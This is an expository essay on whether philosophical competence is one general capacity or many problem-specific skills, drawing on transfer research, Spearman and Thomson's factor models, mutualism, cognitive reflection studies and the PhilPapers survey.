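# Is philosophical competence one general capacity or many problem-specific skills?

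## What the question asks and the three main answers

Philosophical competence is the ability to do philosophy well, which means judging cases, finding hidden assumptions, drawing distinctions, and building and testing arguments and theories. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how general this ability is. On the general-capacity view, one ability or method underlies good work on all philosophical problems. On the bundle view, philosophical competence is a collection of separate skills, each specific to a subfield such as ethics, to one concept, or even to a single problem.

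Suppose an epistemologist, a specialist in the theory of knowledge, has spent fifteen years on puzzles about luck. In her stock example, someone glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. That person has a true belief and a good reason for it, yet does not seem to know the time. A colleague now asks her about population ethics, the branch of ethics that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The colleague wants to know whether a world of ten billion very happy people is better than a world with a vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If the better world is the one with the larger sum of happiness, then the second world is better as long as its population is large enough, and many people find that hard to accept.

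Some of her practice ought to help. She is used to testing general claims, such as the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, against imagined counterexamples, and the argument against adding up happiness uses the same method. But she does not know which repairs the specialists have already tried. She might propose comparing average happiness instead of the sum. The flaw in that proposal is that if everyone alive is in agony, adding people whose agony is slightly milder raises the average and so counts as an improvement. The two views differ on questions such as whether she would find that flaw unaided, and how quickly.

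Another reason to doubt that skill carries over between subfields is that judgments about knowledge and judgments about harm seem to come from different mental processes, as Egler and Ross (2018) point out in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*. People apparently judge what others know with the same automatic "mind-reading" that they use to predict behaviour, and its typical error is to treat others as if they shared one's own information. Verdicts on trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one, draw on emotional reactions. They also depend on the order of the cases, since people who have just considered pushing a bystander in front of the trolley are more likely to condemn pulling a lever that diverts it. An epistemologist may have learned to correct for the error about other people's information but have no practice in discounting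 an emotional reaction. Extending this point from trolley cases to population ethics is a guess. The processes also don't match subfields neatly, because moral considerations can affect judgments about knowledge too, as Egler and Ross note.

### The work of philosophy

Philosophers do several different things when they work on a problem, and one person may do some of them better than others:

- judging cases, that is, giving a verdict on an imagined situation, such as whether its protagonist knows something or acts wrongly
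- inventing cases that put pressure on a theory
- working out which feature of a case prompts the verdict, and whether that feature ought to matter
- finding inconsistencies, missing steps and hidden assumptions in an argument
- clarifying concepts and drawing distinctions
- building arguments and theories and tracing their consequences
- weighing whole theories against each other when every one of them has some cost

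Even work on cases takes several forms. Philosophers use the stopped clock to refute a definition. The ship of Theseus, whose parts are all replaced during a voyage, pulls people towards two incompatible answers, and philosophers use it to show that a concept needs more care. Egler and Ross distinguish both uses from a critical one, in which a philosopher asks why a case produces the verdict it does. Their example is Tamar Gendler, who examined well-known stories about personal identity and concluded that some are too far from ordinary life for people's verdicts on them to count for much. A philosopher could be very good at this critical work while having quite ordinary first reactions to cases.

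Skill is distinct from knowledge of a literature and from dispositions such as curiosity, patience and a willingness to give up a favourite view, which affect how often and for how long people use their skill. If the epistemologist does badly on population ethics, she may lack a skill, may not have read the papers, or may be bored. Only the lack of skill would count directly for the bundle view. The three are hard to separate in practice, because noticing that an argument has overlooked an alternative usually requires knowing some alternatives.

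### Near and far transfer

Psychologists use "transfer" to mean improvement on tasks a person has not practised. Near transfer is transfer to similar tasks. For example, a person who drives one car can drive other models, and knowing how to cook spaghetti Bolognese is useful for chicken pasta (Sala and Gobet, 2017, *Does Far Transfer Exist?*). Far transfer is transfer to dissimilar tasks, as from mathematics to Latin. According to the common-elements theory, which goes back to the early twentieth century, transfer depends on how many features two fields share, so near transfer should be frequent and far transfer rare.

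Population ethics is near to the theory of knowledge in some respects but not in others. The two share a form of argument, a style of writing and the conventions of seminar discussion, but few facts or technical results. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that nearness has several dimensions. They described nine along which transfer can vary, including subject matter, the physical and social setting, the time that has passed and the purpose of the task, and thought it a mistake to estimate one overall size for far transfer. When a colleague asks an epistemologist about population ethics in a seminar, little changes except the subject. If a government committee asked her to rank actual policies by the end of a meeting, several dimensions would change at once.

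*A Special Issue Introduction*, which covers research on cognitive psychology in education, describes two separate difficulties that distance creates. The learner has to extract a principle from the situation in which she met it, and then recognise that it applies to a new situation that looks different. The epistemologist might know exactly the move the population problem requires and never think of making it.

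Generality also differs from transfer. One ability could help a person with every philosophical problem even if practising philosophy didn't improve it, just as height helps in both basketball and volleyball though neither sport makes anyone taller. Chess may draw on an ability of this kind. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but they find little evidence that chess lessons raise those scores. The general-capacity view therefore has two versions, one about talent and one about a learnable method, and evidence for the talent version is not evidence that training on one philosophical problem will help with others.

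### Three models

Researchers who followed philosophy students at the University of Warsaw divided the possible answers into three models of case judgment. Each model predicts a different pattern as a student moves through a degree.

- The method model: students learn a general method of handling thought experiments. As a student gets better at it, her judgments should change on cases from every part of philosophy, whatever course she happens to be taking.
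- The subfield model: students learn theories and ways of classifying cases that belong to one subfield. A course in epistemology should change a student's judgments on all cases about knowledge, including those that the teacher never mentioned, and need not affect her judgments in ethics.
- The restricted model: a skill covers one concept or part of one, and judgments change piecemeal. A student might come to judge lucky true beliefs differently and go on judging other cases about knowledge exactly as before.

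The method model applies the learnable version of the general-capacity view to verdicts on cases. The subfield and restricted models are broad and narrow forms of the bundle view. In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and colleagues (2010) had earlier considered three things philosophers might gain from training, which suggest how each model could come about. Practical know-how with hypothetical situations would help across philosophy. Mastery of established theories would help mainly in the subfield they belong to, and a better mental scheme of a concept might help only with that concept. Weinberg and colleagues found no good reason to think that any of the three protects philosophers from the errors that lay people make.

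At its narrowest, the restricted model describes something that is hardly a skill. In *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*, Stichter (2015) defines skill as involving some flexibility in how a person reaches a result. A student who has merely learned that the accepted verdict on the stopped clock is "he does not know" has learned a fact about philosophers rather than a skill. The Warsaw students changed their verdicts mostly on cases that their teachers had discussed, so they may have acquired a narrow skill or merely learned the accepted verdicts.

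The three models also differ on the other activities, which the Warsaw researchers did not test. Suppose an epistemologist is good at finding hidden assumptions in arguments about luck. If the method model is right, she should also be good at finding them in a paper on population ethics once she has learned the vocabulary. If the subfield model is right, she should be good at it throughout epistemology, from scepticism to the reliability of testimony, but unremarkable in ethics. If the restricted model is right, she should be good at it only when the argument is about luck. Similarly, if the method model is right, someone who has produced a good theory of knowledge should produce good theories of other things, but the restricted model gives no reason to expect this.

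The answer may well differ between activities. Checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises is largely a matter of form and might be quite a general skill, while a sense of what makes a life barely worth living might not be. Skills could also divide by activity instead of by topic. Someone might be good at finding flaws in arguments on any subject but bad at building theories on every subject, and so have neither a single general capacity nor a set of problem-specific skills. Egler and Ross reject the view that nearly all philosophers share one package of general skills. They prefer the view that some philosophers have specific skills they can use in a narrow range of contexts.

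Many philosophers take the general view for granted. Jonardon Ganeri stated it in "Taking Philosophy Forward", an August 2018 book review discussed in Daily Nous' *Two Models for Expanding The Canon* (2018). He describes methods such as debate, weighing evidence and clarifying concepts as "instruments in the management of disagreement". They form a basic tool kit that philosophers share, which for Ganeri explains why a department's Aristotle specialists question a visiting speaker as readily as its philosopher of mathematics does. They all look for inconsistencies, unstated assumptions, missing steps and explanations the speaker has overlooked. Ganeri does not think these tools are enough, however. He says in the same review that nobody can sensibly claim to be a philosopher of language without knowing Frege's ideas.

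The fact that philosophers ask questions at talks outside their own fields is weaker evidence of a general capacity than it seems, because it doesn't show how good the questions are. In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, Kilov draws on research in other fields to argue that experts often cannot transfer their proficiency even to similar domains.

### Testing without an answer key

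Giving philosophers problems from many subfields and counting their right answers could settle much of this, but nobody has a list of right answers. A question is verifiable if a proof, an experiment or an outcome can check its answer. Parts of logic and decision theory consist of verifiable questions, but most of philosophy does not. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a player may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has already put a fortune in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Nobody can verify which choice is right. Egler and Ross cite a poll of *Guardian* readers in which 31,854 votes split 53.5% to 46.5%.

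If experts do the marking, someone still has to identify the experts. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, uses the term "cognitive island" for a field whose experts only other experts can evaluate, because outsiders have no test of their own and the field has no link to another field that has one. Much of philosophy appears to fit this description. The lack of an answer key may also hamper learners, since Stichter, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, holds that reliable intuition needs practice with quick and unequivocal feedback. Some philosophers infer that trained philosophers' intuitions deserve no more trust than novices' do, but Bach disputes this in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*.

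Much of the research on philosophers' judgments grew out of a dispute over the expertise defence, the claim that trained philosophers judge cases more reliably than lay people, so that lay people's errors do not discredit philosophers' judgments. *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* explains that supporters often argue by analogy that nobody doubts mathematicians just because untrained people make mistakes in mathematics. The defence could succeed for all of philosophy at once if the method model is right, but if skills are narrow, its supporters have to make the case again for each kind of judgment.

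Without an answer key, researchers measure substitutes for correctness. One is consistency, meaning whether a person gives the same verdict on the same case when the wording changes or some months have passed. But people can be consistently wrong, and a philosopher who has published a view on the stopped-clock case has reasons to repeat it that are unrelated to insight.

Competence can be tested by checking whether a person's verdicts resist irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases or whether outcomes are described as "lives saved" or "lives lost". If a verdict flips with the order, at least one of the answers was wrong, even if it is unclear which. But each bias needs its own test, and a person free of all the known biases may still reason badly. Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, also argues that philosophers already know the standard cases and principles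 while lay people do not, so the same questionnaire sets the two groups different tasks.

Agreement with textbook answers, the verdicts that most philosophers accept and teach, is easy to score, but a student can achieve it by attending lectures. The measure also penalises people who depart from the consensus for good reasons. Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper turned philosophers against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, would have failed a test built on that definition. Many of the hardest questions, including those of population ethics, also have no textbook answer.

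Reasoning tests, such as those universities use for admission, have answer keys and can show whether someone finds the unstated assumption in a paragraph. They don't measure the ability to pose a new question, or to spend a year on a theory and then see what is wrong with it. A high score may also reflect general intelligence more than anything philosophers learn.

The answer matters to AI developers because they can train a system on mathematics and programming by checking its answers automatically, but they can't do this for most philosophical questions. If there is a learnable general method, practice on a limited set of concrete problems might improve a system's handling of questions that nobody thought to include. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has suggested that philosophy may be a slow but very general way of solving problems. If the restricted model is closer to the truth, a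 system could argue well about knowledge and still mishandle the ethics of creating people, and its developers would have to find such gaps one at a time.

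## What correlated test scores can and cannot show

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and this is the oldest evidence for a single general ability. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared how boys at an English preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and a listening test that involved judging which of two similar notes was higher. Every pair of rankings agreed to some extent. On the usual scale, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, classics correlated with French at 0.83, and even music and mathematics correlated at 0.51. Spearman concluded that all these activities draw, in different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

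His main result came from testing only 22 boys, but later researchers found the same pattern with very different tests and in many populations. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical dimension called the general factor, or *g*. It typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the differences in people's scores on intelligence tests.

If philosophical problems follow this pattern, people who are good at ethics will tend to be good at epistemology too. The general-capacity view has an obvious explanation, but the bundle view's explanation fits the data equally well.

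### One ability or a hundred skills

In the simplest version of Spearman's model, a person's score on a test has two parts:

score = loading × *g* + specific part

The loading is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly the test depends on *g*. The specific part covers whatever matters only for that test, including luck, and is unrelated to *g* and to the specific parts of other tests. If all scores are standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, because *g* is all they share. As an invented example, suppose the loadings were 0.8 for an ethics test, 0.7 for epistemology, 0.6 for decision theory and 0.5 for metaphysics. Ethics and epistemology would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

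Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced such correlations with dice. He made up ten "tests", each scored by adding up certain dice. Of his 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 towards two to five, so no die counted towards all ten. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, as if testing 36 boys. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor.

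Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, which made the demonstration look contrived. Tredoux (2025) recounts in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson left them to chance in later versions. A version for philosophy could start with 100 small, independent skills, so that a person's level on one doesn't help predict her level on another. Each test draws on some of these skills at random, and a person's score is the sum of her levels on them. For example, the ethics test might draw on 64 of the skills, the epistemology test on 49, the decision theory test on 36 and the metaphysics test on 25.

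Ethics uses 64% of the pool, so on average it should use 64% of the 49 skills that epistemology needs, or 31.36. The expected correlation is the number of shared skills divided by the square root of the product of the two totals: 31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 31.36 / 56 = 0.56. The square root of the product of the two shares, √(0.64 × 0.49), gives the same answer.

| Pair of tests | One ability: product of loadings | Skills in common, on average | Many skills: root of product of shares |
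|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, epistemology | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 31.36 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 |
| Ethics, decision theory | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 23.04 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |
| Ethics, metaphysics | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 16.00 | √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40 |
| Epistemology, decision theory | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 17.64 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |
| Epistemology, metaphysics | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 12.25 | √(0.49 × 0.25) = 0.35 |
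| Decision theory, metaphysics | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 9.00 | √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30 |

The columns agree because each share is the square of the corresponding loading, and squaring converts any set of positive loadings into shares. Spearman's favourite check can't distinguish one ability from many skills either. He split four tests into two pairs, multiplied the two pairs' correlations, and checked whether every way of pairing gave the same product. Here all three do: 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. (For the four school subjects in Spearman's table, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.) One ability would produce this regularity, but so would random overlap among many skills.

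Thomson concluded only that the correlations leave open whether general ability exists. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, who worked out how to fit his model to real data in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), call the two models "statistically indistinguishable". So correlations between philosophers' scores in different subfields would count only against an extreme version of the bundle view, on which the skills used in different subfields are unrelated.

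### Abilities that help each other, and shared bottlenecks

Correlations can also arise among abilities that start out separate. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water may also have more kinds of fish and plants because each feature helps to sustain the others, so biologists need not posit a single "lake quality" to explain the pattern. Abilities may be related in the same way. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, which let people use their memory more efficiently. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism.

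In one simulation, 1,000 imaginary people each had 16 abilities. Each ability had its own limit to growth, set independently of the others, and slightly boosted the growth of the other 15. Once growth stopped, the level of each ability equaled its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other levels. The limits averaged 3 and the abilities settled at about 12, so most of each person's final level came from these boosts. The abilities correlated at about 0.5 and fitted a model with one general factor, although the simulation contained no such factor. Without the boosts, the correlations were close to zero.

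On this account, two people can be equally good all round for different reasons. One philosopher may have started with an excellent memory for arguments and another with a talent for noticing ambiguity, and each strength then helped their other abilities improve.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed another alternative, process overlap theory, in 2016. It develops Thomson's idea and specifies which processes overlap. Some are specific to a kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others belong to "executive attention", which includes keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between tasks. Many tests require executive attention, but no single process is necessary for every item on every test.

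Process overlap theory also differs from Thomson's model in how the processes combine. In Thomson's model, the score is a sum, so a strong skill makes up for a weak one. In process overlap theory, a person has to meet a problem's attention and verbal demands separately. If she has a 90% chance of managing the verbal part and a 50% chance of managing the attention part, her chance of solving the problem is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. An epistemologist might know every distinction a problem in population ethics requires and still fail because she loses track of which populations she is comparing.

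Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, simulated people with 200 independent processes, 50 of them executive. Verbal and spatial items drew on six executive processes and 14 specific ones on average, and reasoning items drew on 14 executive processes and six specific ones. The resulting scores fitted a standard model with *g* at the top. They also formed verbal, spatial and reasoning clusters like those in real scores, which Thomson's random draws do not produce. The theory implies that several attention processes should each explain a separate part of *g*, but when Conway and colleagues reanalysed three existing datasets, only one measure of executive function did so. They attribute this mostly to the methods of the earlier studies.

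### The case for *g* as a real cause

Tredoux argues that Thomson divided *g* into pieces without getting rid of it. In Thomson's sampling model, any small skill may contribute to any test. Tredoux's point is that each skill is therefore already a bit of general ability, and the share of these skills that a test draws on is its *g* loading under another name. In *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016), Deary, Cox and Ritchie endorse a similar remark by the psychologist Cyril Burt that a bushel of wheat remains a bushel even if one insists that it consists of innumerable grains.

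This is a good reply if the only aim is to predict who will do well, but a weaker one if the aim is to teach, because a teacher can work on only a few specific skills at a time and needs to know whether the others will improve as well.

Van der Maas and colleagues summarise empirical objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of *g*, raised against the idea that tests correlate because they share many small processes. If that idea were right, complex tests should have the highest loadings on *g*, yet some very narrow tests have high loadings too. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards should share most of their processes, but they correlate only modestly, while some visual and memory tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage should impair many abilities at once, but sometimes it impairs just one. The objection about digits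 is the weakest, because it assumes that one can tell which processes a task uses by looking at it. The objection about brain damage is harder to answer if every test draws on a large random sample of mental processes, but it does not count against a theory with specialised processes.

If abilities become correlated by helping each other grow, as mutualism claims, the general factor should become stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) reports data on 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The general factor did become stronger up to about age ten, but only slightly, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. This counts against mutualism, though not decisively, and the paper stresses the study's limitations.

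Deary and colleagues object to process overlap because psychologists measure executive processes with much the same kinds of test that they use to measure *g*, so calling one the source of the other explains little. They prefer to look for causes in the brain. In one of their studies of older people, several measures of brain structure and health together accounted for about 20% of the differences in *g*. They suggest that many partly unrelated biological influences combine to make a brain more or less efficient, and that this efficiency affects performance on every test. If so, *g* is a real cause of test scores and has many causes itself. But they accept that nobody can yet choose between Spearman's and Thomson's ideas on statistical or biological grounds.

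### Training ten skills

Interventions can reveal differences that correlations hide. Suppose that, in the model with 100 skills, a course raises ten of the 64 skills used in ethics by one standard deviation each. Ethics scores rise by 10 points, or 1.25 standard deviations, since the standard deviation of a sum of 64 independent skills is √64 = 8. The effect on epistemology depends on which ten skills the course trains. About 31 of the 64 are also useful in epistemology. If all ten are among those 31, epistemology scores rise by 10/7, or 1.43 standard deviations, and if none are, they do not change.

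If there is one general ability, *g*, and training cannot change it, the course improves only the part of the ethics score that is specific to ethics. Epistemology scores stay the same whichever ten skills the teacher picks. If training can raise *g*, scores in epistemology, decision theory and metaphysics should all improve in proportion to their loadings on *g*, and the choice of exercises should matter only if some raise *g* more than others.

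Running the course once, with a random mixture of exercises, would not tell the models apart. Of ten ethics skills chosen at random, an average of 4.9 are also epistemology skills, 3.6 are decision theory skills and 2.5 are metaphysics skills. The expected gains are therefore 4.9/7, 3.6/6 and 2.5/5, or 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. A rise of one standard deviation in *g* would produce the same gains. Researchers would have to train different groups on different parts of ethics and see whether the pattern of gains in the other subfields differs between the groups. Studies of philosophy teaching usually make a coarser comparison, between students who took a course and students who did not.

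In the simulation of mutualism by van der Maas and colleagues, people's final levels do not depend on where they started, so a brief boost to one ability would fade. But by the same equations, a lasting increase in one ability's limit would eventually raise every other ability by about a sixth as much as it raised that one. If an ethics course produced such an increase, students would improve in epistemology some time after the course, as they went on learning. Under process overlap theory, attention training could help in every subfield where attention was the obstacle, while training in the concepts of ethics would help only with problems that use them.

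We may also be able to tell the models apart without any training. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a research note, points out that if one factor lies behind four tests, people's scores must fall along a single line once all the noise is removed, whereas scores that depend on a large number of skills need not. But a lasting talent for metaphysics alone would also move someone off the line, and Spearman's model allows for such talents in its specific parts.

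### What a test of philosophers would need

None of the researchers in this dispute tested the same people on problems in ethics, epistemology, decision theory and metaphysics. Their evidence comes from school subjects, intelligence tests, dice and simulations, so we cannot use it to estimate actual factor loadings for the four subfields.

A battery of philosophical tasks would have to include an ordinary intelligence test. Suppose ethics and epistemology scores correlated at 0.56, and each correlated at 0.7 with the intelligence test. Intelligence by itself would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between them, which leaves little for a distinctively philosophical ability to explain. The battery would also need several kinds of task in each subfield. Otherwise, a high correlation between ethics and epistemology might only mean that both tests involved finding flaws in short arguments.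 Similar doubts apply to the general factors researchers find in AI models' benchmark scores.

Correlations between test scores also depend on who takes the tests. Spearman thought university students were a poor sample for studying the natural relations between abilities, because they concentrate on the subjects that serve their main purpose. Professional philosophers have specialised for much longer. An ethicist who has not thought about decision theory for twenty years may do badly at it whatever her general ability, so a sample of specialists could make a real general capacity look weak. Testing beginners would avoid that problem, but a test easy enough for them may not measure the ability to do good philosophical work.

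## How philosophical reasoning and wisdom vary between people

Nobody has scored the same people on problems from several subfields of philosophy, but researchers have measured traits that could affect a person's work in all of them. The best studied is reflectiveness, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind. It could plausibly be part of a general capacity, because hasty judgments need checking whether the case is about knowledge or harm.

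### Reflectiveness

The standard measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems published by Shane Frederick in 2005. In one, 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the test-taker has to work out how long 100 machines would need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people think of 100 minutes. Almost anyone can follow this reasoning, so researchers treat "100 minutes" as a sign that someone did not stop to check. Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, notes some support for this from people who solved such problems aloud. Those who answered correctly had usually reconsidered their first idea or given a reason for a different one, while those who gave the tempting wrong answer usually had not.

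Livengood, Sytsma, Feltz and colleagues (2010), in *Philosophical Temperament*, gave the test to more than 4,000 people with and without philosophical training. Those with training did better, even compared with untrained people who had the same level of education. The researchers also tested statistically whether training caused the difference, but the results were inconclusive.

Byrd found a similar advantage in two later studies. The first, from 2014, had 594 participants, more than half of whom had a doctorate in philosophy or were working towards one. Participants solved an average of 2.34 of the three problems. For comparison, Byrd lists earlier averages of 1.98 for Yale students, 1.39 for online workers and 1.01 for residents of New Haven, where Yale is. The gap within the 2014 sample was modest. In a blog post about the study, *Certain Philosophical Views Correlate with Reasoning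 Errors …even among PhDs*, Byrd puts the advantage of people with or pursuing a philosophy doctorate at about a third of a standard deviation, and adds that many of them still got one or two problems wrong.

These scores are hard to interpret because the test is famous and resembles a mathematics test. In the 2014 study, 28% of participants had seen the questions before and 13% knew the answers. Byrd therefore gave the 705 people in the second study, in 2019, 14 newer problems, most of them without any mathematics. One asks whether it follows that roses are flowers if all flowers have petals and roses have petals. It doesn't, because the premises allow other things to have petals too, but people tend to accept the argument because its conclusion is true. Philosophical training predicted better scores on these problems too. Among people with advanced training, those who had studied philosophy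 for longer also did better, but the number of philosophy courses they had taught made no difference.

Some evidence suggests that reflectiveness is fairly general. Byrd cites studies in which people who were more reflective about mathematics were also more reflective about logic, physics and probability. In a small study published in 1991, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people to defend their explanations of social problems rather than answer trick questions. The philosophers always offered real evidence, alternative theories, counterarguments and rebuttals, though none of them had special knowledge of the topics. Kuhn concluded, in a passage quoted in Byrd's blog post, that people can attain "expertise in the reasoning process itself, independent of any particular content". This is what the method model predicts for work on arguments. But Kuhn's philosophers were five graduate students,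 and people who reach graduate school in philosophy may have argued well before they started.

### Philosophy students in their first week

Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) looked for such selection effects in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* They tested 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Few if any of the students had studied philosophy before. The students took a less mathematical version of the reflection test with four problems, such as how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died. (He has 8.) Prinzing and Vazquez compared the students with US adults who had taken the same test in an earlier study.

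The students gave more correct answers than adults at every level of education, including those with graduate degrees. They also gave fewer of the tempting wrong answers than adults without a degree, though not significantly fewer than graduates. Prinzing and Vazquez suspect that philosophers' greater reflectiveness comes mostly or entirely from who takes up philosophy. However, they compared the students with American adults in general, not with other students at Chapel Hill, a selective university. Some of the students' advantage may therefore reflect who gets into the university rather than who chooses philosophy.

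Open-mindedness showed a different pattern. On a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing views, first-week students were no different from other adults. But in Prinzing and Vazquez's reanalysis of Byrd's 2019 data, people with a bachelor's or master's degree in philosophy scored much higher on a similar questionnaire than people with the same level of degree in another subject. Studying philosophy may therefore affect open-mindedness, but the two comparisons used different people and different questionnaires. Both questionnaires also asked people to describe themselves, and philosophy students soon learn that they are expected to agree that people should revise their beliefs in light of new evidence.

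The same reanalysis casts doubt on the idea that reflectiveness explains exceptional philosophical ability. Philosophers with doctorates did no better on measures of reflection, logic or open-mindedness than doctors, lawyers and other people with doctoral or professional degrees. Both groups scored close to the maximum, though, so a harder test might separate them.

### Reflectiveness and philosophical views

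Reflectiveness is also somewhat connected to what people believe. In the 2019 study, Byrd asked for views on 19 philosophical questions, on a scale from firmly accepting one position to firmly accepting its rival. Answers to eight of the questions clearly correlated with scores on at least one of the reflection tests. People who gave more right answers on the new test were more likely to be atheists (a correlation of 0.35, the largest found), to think that the mind is physical (0.29), and to think that one should divert the trolley to save five people (0.19).

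Most of these links disappeared once Byrd controlled for numeracy, logical ability, open-mindedness, personality, philosophical training, age and gender, but three remained. People who gave more of the tempting wrong answers were more likely to believe in God. People who gave more right answers were more likely to think that science describes the fundamental nature of the world, and to think that a name such as "Santa Claus" need not refer to anything that exists. The result about names is shaky because it ran in the opposite direction in the 2014 study, before Byrd changed the wording of the question, and because both right answers and tempting wrong answers predicted the same view in the final analysis.

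None of this shows that reflective people reach better answers, since nobody can check whether God exists. Byrd suggests that reflective people may be more inclined to question whatever view is usual in their community. That would fit other researchers' finding that the link between reflection and atheism is weaker in less religious societies. If Byrd is right, the same good habit could lead people to different conclusions in different places.

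The results suggest that, even within ethics, reflectiveness may influence people's judgments about cases without influencing which theory they accept. People with better reflection scores were more willing to divert the trolley, but they were no more likely to accept consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. Willingness to divert the trolley correlated only weakly with acceptance of the theory, at 0.25 in the first study and 0.10 in the second.

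### Personality and judgments about free will

If philosophers learn a general method for handling cases, it should reduce the influence of irrelevant factors, such as how sociable they are. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested this with the question of whether people can be free and responsible if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists say they can, and incompatibilists say they can't.

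Pacific Standard's *Extraverts More Likely to Believe in Free Will* describes a study of 121 people from German mailing lists for students and staff in philosophy and psychology. Participants filled in a questionnaire about extraversion. They then read that, according to many neuroscientists, chemical and neural processes completely cause our decisions, followed by a story about John, who kills a shop owner because he needs money. They rated how far they agreed that John was morally responsible, that he acted of his own free will and that the decision was up to him.

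Schulz and colleagues tested people's knowledge of the free will debate with ten true-or-false statements, such as the false statement that the trolley problem is about two trains on a collision course. A right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one, and "I don't know" scored zero. People who knew more were more likely to be incompatibilists, and knowledge accounted for 9% of the differences in judgment. But warmth, one part of extraversion, accounted for about another 5%, roughly as much as among people with no training. Warmer people were more likely to judge that John was free and responsible. So learning about free will seems to shift people's judgments without removing the influence of their personality.

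Many of the participants may not have been experts. When Schulz and colleagues tried out the knowledge test on 44 philosophy graduate students, the average score was only 2.9 out of 10. The test measures knowledge of names and positions in the debate, and a person could know all of them without being good at judging cases.

Later evidence suggests that the effect of extraversion depends on the case. Feltz and Cokely (2019) combined the results of 25 studies in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*. The correlation between extraversion and compatibilist judgments was about 0.22 for cases with emotionally charged acts such as murder, but 0.09 when people considered the abstract question of whether free will is compatible with determinism. The second correlation is not statistically different from zero, although the uncertainty is large enough that the two could be much the same. If the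 difference is real, extraverts and introverts may differ mainly in how they react to emotionally charged acts, and might agree on the abstract question. An epistemologist whose work doesn't involve judging such acts would then have little reason to worry about the influence of extraversion.

### Specialists and other philosophers

The PhilPapers survey is the largest source on what philosophers believe. For the 2020 edition, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 completed the survey. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) compares the answers of specialists in each question's subfield with everyone else's.

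The gap between specialists and other philosophers was by far the biggest in the philosophy of religion. Among those who chose between theism and atheism, 78% of specialists were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. And 74% of specialists, but only 13% of others, thought that design explains why the laws of physics seem finely tuned for life. The gaps were smaller elsewhere. Decision theorists were more likely than other philosophers to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and specialists in aesthetics were more likely to think that aesthetic value is objective. On some practical questions there was hardly any difference. About 49% of specialists in normative ethics thought it wrong to eat meat, compared with 45% of all respondents.

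There are at least three ways to explain a gap like the one over Newcomb's problem:

- Decision theorists may be more skilled at this kind of reasoning, and so better at seeing what is wrong with the case for taking one box.
- They may know more. For example, they will have met the story of a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Refusing to smoke would be a sign of not having the gene, but it would not protect anyone from cancer. Many decision theorists think that taking only one box makes the same mistake.
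- People who already favoured two boxes may have been more likely to enter decision theory, or to stay in it.

If the gap between specialists and other philosophers comes from skill, it would support the subfield model, since decision theorists would be doing something that equally clever ethicists cannot do. If it comes from knowledge, the general-capacity view could still be right, because an ethicist with good general skills might reach the same answer after a few weeks of reading. If it comes from selection, it would not be evidence about competence. Selection is plausible in the philosophy of religion, since religious people have an obvious reason to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data do not show whether specialising changes people's views or people's views lead them to specialise.

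Philosophers may seldom change their minds in mid-career. Among people who took the survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most answers shifted by less than two percentage points. This suggests that many differences between specialists and others arise early, perhaps in graduate school or before. But these are net figures, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

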